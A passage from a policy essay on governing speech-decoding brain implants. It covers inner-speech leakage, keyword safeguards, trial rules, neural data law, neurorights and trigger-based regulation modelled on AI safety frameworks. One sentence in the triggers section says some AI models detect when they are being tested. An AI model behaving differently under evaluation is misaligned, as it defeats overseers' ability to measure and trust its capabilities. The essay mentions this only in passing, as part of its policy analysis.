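The team then decoded whole imagined sentences in real time, with the error rates shown in the table. Participants had agreed to imagine sentences the researchers gave them, so these results concern cooperative users. The study is still relevant to privacy, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up imagined speech better than chance in all three people tested.

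Further experiments tested for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then reproduced it with a joystick. The software could partly recover the sequence from activity in a speech area of her brain, apparently because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. It could not do so when she memorised a single arrow or a line drawing, which she had less reason to put into words. A second participant showed a weaker effect.

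In another task, two people silently counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. The software in that analysis could output only numbers, so it could not have revealed any other thoughts. When the researchers asked participants to think freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

Kunz and colleagues also tested two safeguards. For people who use attempted speech, they trained a decoder to treat imagined speech as silence. This worked on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it in live use. All three users of the real-time system found that imagining speech took less effort than attempting it. For people who prefer to imagine speaking, the researchers kept the system locked until the user silently said a keyword.

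The keyword system was right 98.75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to one mistake in 80 trials. With so few trials, the true error rate could be nearly 7 per cent. Suppose a user talks to herself 200 times a day while the system is locked, and every error unlocks it. The system would unlock by mistake two or three times a day at the measured rate, and about 13 times at the higher one. The safeguard is promising, but a regulator would need a much longer test before relying on it.

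### Four claims about one implant

The table lists a claim and a response for each band. The review dates are suggestions, spaced further apart in the later bands because less new evidence is likely to arrive each year.

| Band | Claim | Evidence | Possible harm | Fitting response | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use now | Nobody has a speech implant outside a study, but trial participants depend on them | Trial records | Surgical injury, wrong sentences, exposure of recordings | Trial rules and limits on data use | June 2027 |
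| Five-year | Some patients will use one outside a study by 2031 | Long home use by one man, company trials | Leaks of inner speech, loss of support, reuse of recordings | Conditions of approval | December 2027 |
| Twenty-five-year | Healthy people will buy implants that decode imagined speech | Partial success in three patients, a describable route to market | Pressure from employers, unequal access | Principles, standards and draft rules | December 2029 |
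| Speculative | A device will transcribe any thought, even from an unwilling person | None | Loss of all private thought | Clear concepts and a list of warning signs | December 2031 |

Strictly speaking, speech implants do not belong in the first band yet. But an assessor who skipped their row because none are on sale would overlook the trial participants, who need protection today and are the only people the technology can currently harm.

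### Rules for today's trials and headsets

In the United States, a company or university needs an Investigational Device Exemption from the FDA to test an unapproved implant that poses a significant risk. The exemption sets conditions, which the FDA can loosen as evidence accumulates. At first, the man in Card and colleagues' study could use his implant only when a researcher was present, for two to four sessions a week. On day 281, a change to the exemption let his carers connect the equipment themselves. His average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. The early restriction gave the team time to learn about the device, but it also meant that a man who could barely communicate went most of the week without using it.

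In October 2026, the FDA also stopped requiring participants in Paradromics' trial to live within a four-hour drive of one of its three hospitals. More people are now eligible, but someone with an infected implant may be a flight away from the surgeon. Paradromics said it would work out with the hospitals over the coming months how to support participants who live far away. Those arrangements should be ready before the first such participant has surgery.

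Such trials can mainly measure safety, and only roughly. Neuralink plans about six participants in VOICE, and its primary measure is the number of people harmed by the device or surgery within twelve months. If a complication affects one patient in ten, there is a 53 per cent chance (0.9^6) that none of the six will have it. Regulators will therefore need to keep monitoring patients after approval.

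Incorrectly decoded sentences are a less obvious harm. The man in Card and colleagues' study rated about 8 per cent of his sentences as incorrect, or some 14,000 over the study. Most mistakes in conversation are harmless, and he could correct them on screen. But if a doctor asks whether he wants a ventilator, a fluent wrong answer could be disastrous. Hospitals could now, at almost no cost, require staff to ask such questions twice, in different words, and to confirm the answer by another method, such as eye movements.

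Other neural data need protection now because people already use EEG headsets at work. From 1 January 2027, California will bar employers from using AI-enabled workplace tools to collect workers' neural data, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026). The law has exceptions for safety and for some federally regulated defence and aerospace work. The safety exception might cover a headset that warns drivers of fatigue, so the law may do more to stop employers from scoring office workers' concentration than from monitoring drivers' fatigue.

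This fits the first band well because it applies to the existing relationship between employer and worker and does not depend on a forecast about implants. It could also protect people with speech implants who have jobs. Its effect would depend largely on whether the legal definition of neural data covers decoded words as well as the recordings they come from. A review in June 2027 could check whether employers have stopped collecting data or have relabelled their productivity tools as safety equipment.

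### Conditions for approval by 2031

Before approving a speech implant for sale, a regulator could require the maker to measure how often the device outputs words the user did not mean to communicate. Participants would read silently, count, listen to conversations and rehearse a shopping list for several hours with the decoder running. The maker would report the number of unintended words per hour. Researchers already have the methods for this test, and patients could use the results to compare devices.

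The need for such a test depends partly on what the implant decodes. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page invites people with severe speech impairment to "communicate with your thoughts", a phrase that does not distinguish attempted from imagined speech. Paradromics says it has found distinct patterns for the two in its first participant. If that holds in other people, the company could use the difference either to filter out imagined speech or to decode it, so regulators should ask which it intends to do.

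Recordings create a longer-lasting problem. Card and colleagues kept theirs to train later decoders, and Kunz and colleagues put the data needed to check their results in a public archive. Sharing data lets other scientists find mistakes, and participants consented to the research. But a decoder from 2035 may extract more from a recording than anyone could in 2025, and nobody can take back the copies. Consent forms should therefore describe possible future decoding as well as what today's software can do.

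Companies may also want recordings from many people to train a "brain foundation model", a general-purpose AI model trained on brain data and adaptable to many tasks. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, point out that hospitals and researchers have usually collected such data under tight rules. A patient who let a hospital use recordings to improve his own decoder might not have agreed to their use in training a commercial product. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, add that users cannot easily observe or control how these models interpret their brain signals. "Fiduciary" in the title refers to a duty to act in another person's interests, as a trustee must.

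The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, centred its statement of 8 September 2026, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, on this kind of reuse. The Group argues that data protection for individuals is too narrow a focus, and that governments should look at the whole "infrastructure" of devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data.

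Suppose a company trains a model to recognise early signs of ALS, using recordings from 500 consenting patients. It then sells the model to a maker of EEG headsets, which applies it to its customers. The patients' valid consent does not protect those customers, but a rule about inferences could.

ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the Group's five recommendations. The Group wants stronger protection for brain data and for inferences from them, protection for people when others use those inferences in important decisions, responsible development of brain foundation models, more public capacity to oversee the field, and a check of whether existing EU rules are adequate. The check is the easiest to start, and it could prevent lawmakers from duplicating existing rules.

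The Group acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed. It sensibly holds that governance should be proportionate to present capabilities and plausible developments, but officials still have to decide which developments are plausible and how much regulation is proportionate. For speech implants, a mandatory leakage test is proportionate because researchers have already shown that decoders can pick up imagined speech. Banning all recording of inner speech would go too far, since some patients may want to communicate that way.

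### Preparing for healthy users

People with no disability might one day want to write or use a computer by silently imagining words. Companies would probably sell the implants for medical use first, then seek permission to sell them more widely. Paradromics already describes its platform as a way to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and its chief executive expects users to query and control AI models through such implants. If they do, a leak of inner speech would be more serious, because an AI agent might act on a passing thought before the user could correct it.

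RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, examined this kind of use in *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*, released on 2 November 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies, the researchers held nine structured interviews with scientists and company staff in five countries, then tested seven scenarios at a workshop in Brussels. The scenarios included a neurosurgeon recovering from a stroke and a class of students wearing EEG headbands. Their main finding was that no BCI on sale has been shown to reliably raise users' abilities above the normal human level in real-world conditions.

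The experts expected the first real enhancement to be in controlling external devices, followed by speech decoding without surgery. They thought implants might provide new senses in the medium to long term, and that improving thought or emotion would need a much deeper understanding of the brain. RAND Europe and its partner gave no dates for these developments.

Leaving out dates was reasonable with only nine interviews, but it limits how officials can use the sequence. Speech decoding without surgery could come second and still be more than twenty years away. Current methods need a scanner or produce many errors, so being next in the sequence is no reason to move it into the five-year band. Officials would do better to check the sequence against what actually happens. If a company sold an implant that improved memory before anyone could decode speech reliably from outside the skull, they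 should reconsider the rest of the experts' expectations.

According to Nexithon Technologies, the report makes nine recommendations:

- set rules according to what people use a device for
- make sure that people can say no
- deal with unequal access before it becomes entrenched
- safeguard brain data
- favour changes that people can undo
- keep someone answerable for a device throughout its life
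- have regulators work together, within and across countries
- track technical progress and the market
- take account of what society will accept

A regulator judging a use case would ask which ability the device affects, who benefits, who carries the risk and whether people can freely refuse. The answers would differ for a paralysed patient and a call-centre worker with the same speech implant. The patient gains a way to speak, but most of the benefit from the worker's implant may go to her employer. She may also fear losing a promotion if she declines surgery, even if nobody orders her to have it.

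Nexithon Technologies objects that the report is about a type of product that does not exist, while the harms it warns about already come from workplace monitoring. The criticism of the framing is fair, but it also supports several of the recommendations. The right to refuse, protection of neural data and accountability throughout a device's life would help people now, even if nobody ever sells an enhancement. Rules on equity between enhanced and unenhanced people can wait, because nobody yet knows what advantage an implant would give.

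International principles also suit this band, because they can guide national laws without fixing technical details too early. For example, the draft text of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025) asks member states to take "whatever legislative or other measures may be required" to put its principles into effect. A recommendation does not bind states as a treaty would, so its value depends on whether they act on it. By December 2029 an assessor could count how many states have changed a law or given a regulator new duties because of it.

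Industry has also begun to use the principles. The International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* describes a voluntary seal for companies, aligned with UNESCO's recommendation and an earlier one from the OECD. A closed pilot will test the criteria. Voluntary schemes can start quickly, but the companies most likely to misuse data have the least reason to join. The OECD's *Brain‑computer interfaces and the governance system* lists standards and corporate self-governance among several tools for a field that has few rules of its own.

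### The dispute over neurorights

Some scholars want stronger protection before the technology spreads. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, and separately the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues, called for new human rights to protect the brain and mind. These are now known as "neurorights", and the best-known example is mental privacy. Supporters argue that companies will resist limits once they have built businesses on brain data, an instance of the Collingridge dilemma. They also think a right should cover methods not yet invented, so that lawmakers do not have to start again with each device.

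In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain–Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues argue for early rules in EU law, partly on the basis of the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious possible harm before scientists are certain of it. They also complain that the EU funds medical research on BCIs with little attention to ethics. TechEthos (2023), a European policy brief, takes a middle position and recommends defining neurorights within the EU's existing framework of fundamental rights.

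Opponents doubt that new rights would add much, because existing human rights already protect privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* lists publications from the UN Human Rights Council, the European Parliament's research service, and the Council of Europe and the OECD that found no evident need for new rights. The Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for new human rights from its website's mission statement. That suggests a change of strategy, though the foundation still campaigns for laws on brain data.

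Both sides can cite a case from Chile. Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator, bought an EEG headset from the company Emotiv. Under the free licence he chose, he could not access his own recordings, but the company could keep and share them. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated his constitutional rights.

Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, so supporters of early rules can cite one that later proved useful. But the headset was an ordinary product, and the problem was what the company did with a customer's data. The case is good evidence for acting on devices already in use, but much weaker evidence for a law written for machines that read thoughts.

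Early laws can also hinder research. US states define brain data differently, which makes it harder for basic researchers to collect and share them, José Muñoz argues in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, would regulate what people do with the data instead of imposing the same restrictions on everything that comes from a brain.

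Under a use-based law, a hospital could use an implant's recordings to improve a patient's decoder. A company would need separate consent to train a general model on them, and an insurer could not use them to predict how fast the patient's disease will progress. Such a law would be hard to enforce, because regulators can easily see that a company holds brain recordings but may need an inspection or a whistleblower to learn what it does with them. So a sensible law would also limit how long companies can keep recordings.

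Other critics worry about falling behind foreign competitors. NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that China has moved faster from first human trials to approval and payment for implants. This is an argument against slow approval procedures, but not against privacy rules such as a ban on selling patients' recordings to insurers, which would not delay trials.

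The two sides disagree less if they first say which band they mean. Limits on data use and coercion are justified now, because companies and employers already have brain data. To write a detailed law on machines that transcribe any thought, lawmakers would have to guess how the machines work, who owns them and what they can detect. The experiments so far suggest that lawmakers could easily guess wrong, since much of human thinking may not consist of words. A general right that does not name a technology is the safer way to protect people from risks in the speculative band. António Guterres's proposed ban on coercive brain tests in justice systems, as Inside BCI describes it, is similar because it would cover claims to read thoughts whether or not the method works.

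### Triggers instead of dates

Officials who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. AI companies have used this idea in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In outline, a company names a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. It decides which test results would indicate that capability and which safeguards the capability would require. It then tests new models and strengthens its safeguards if one produces those results.

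The main advantage of a trigger is that nobody has to forecast a date. If progress is fast, the safeguard comes sooner, and if the capability never arrives, nobody has to put the full safeguard in place. A trigger also makes it harder to postpone action, because people have agreed in advance on how much evidence is enough.

In practice, it has been hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had not established that it had. This was cautious, but another company could have treated the same uncertainty as permission to continue. Tests can also miss abilities that users later discover, and some models detect when someone is testing them.

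Companies also write their own thresholds and can change them. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company set conditions on such changes, and a safeguard that only one developer adopts may do little good. But the clause makes OpenAI's requirements depend on competitors' behaviour as well as on the danger.

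Timing is a further problem. A trigger works only if

time from trigger to harm > time to notice it + lead time of the safeguard

The word error rate of attempted-speech decoders fell from 23.8 per cent to 2.5 per cent in about a year, though in different people. If decoding of private inner speech improves as fast, it would become similarly accurate about a year after the first intelligible transcript. Officials who wait for that transcript, then take six months to confirm it and six years to pass a law, would be more than five years late. A software update that makes the decoder ignore imagined speech might be ready in time. To pass the law in time, officials would have to choose an earlier trigger or finish most of the drafting beforehand.

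An earlier trigger causes more false alarms. Researchers have already detected signs of silent counting, and treating that as an emergency would have led to rules based on a very limited result. One solution is to respond to early signs with inexpensive steps and reserve expensive ones for later signs.

| Trigger for speech implants | Who can confirm it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A company applies to start a pivotal trial | The regulator | The company must measure leaks of inner speech and fund long-term support |
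| A decoder outputs whole sentences that users did not mean to communicate | An independent laboratory, with the users' consent | Makers must install and test a block on inner speech, and officials begin drafting wider rules |
| A company seeks permission to sell to healthy people | The regulator | Lawmakers complete rules for employers and insurers before sales begin |
| A device outside the skull decodes imagined speech from people who resist | Two independent laboratories | Governments restrict who may own and use such devices |

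Some harms can occur without further technical progress. An employer can pressure workers to wear an inaccurate headset, and a company can go bankrupt while its implants still work. Safeguards against these risks need triggers based on the number of users or the maker's finances. For instance, once 100 people depend on a company's speech implant, the regulator could require the company to deposit enough money to support them for ten years.

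Each trigger also needs a date by which officials will check it, even if nobody has reported anything. Otherwise, a company that stops publishing error rates could cross a threshold without outsiders knowing. If no one has tested commercial speech decoders for leaks by December 2027, the regulator should commission a test.
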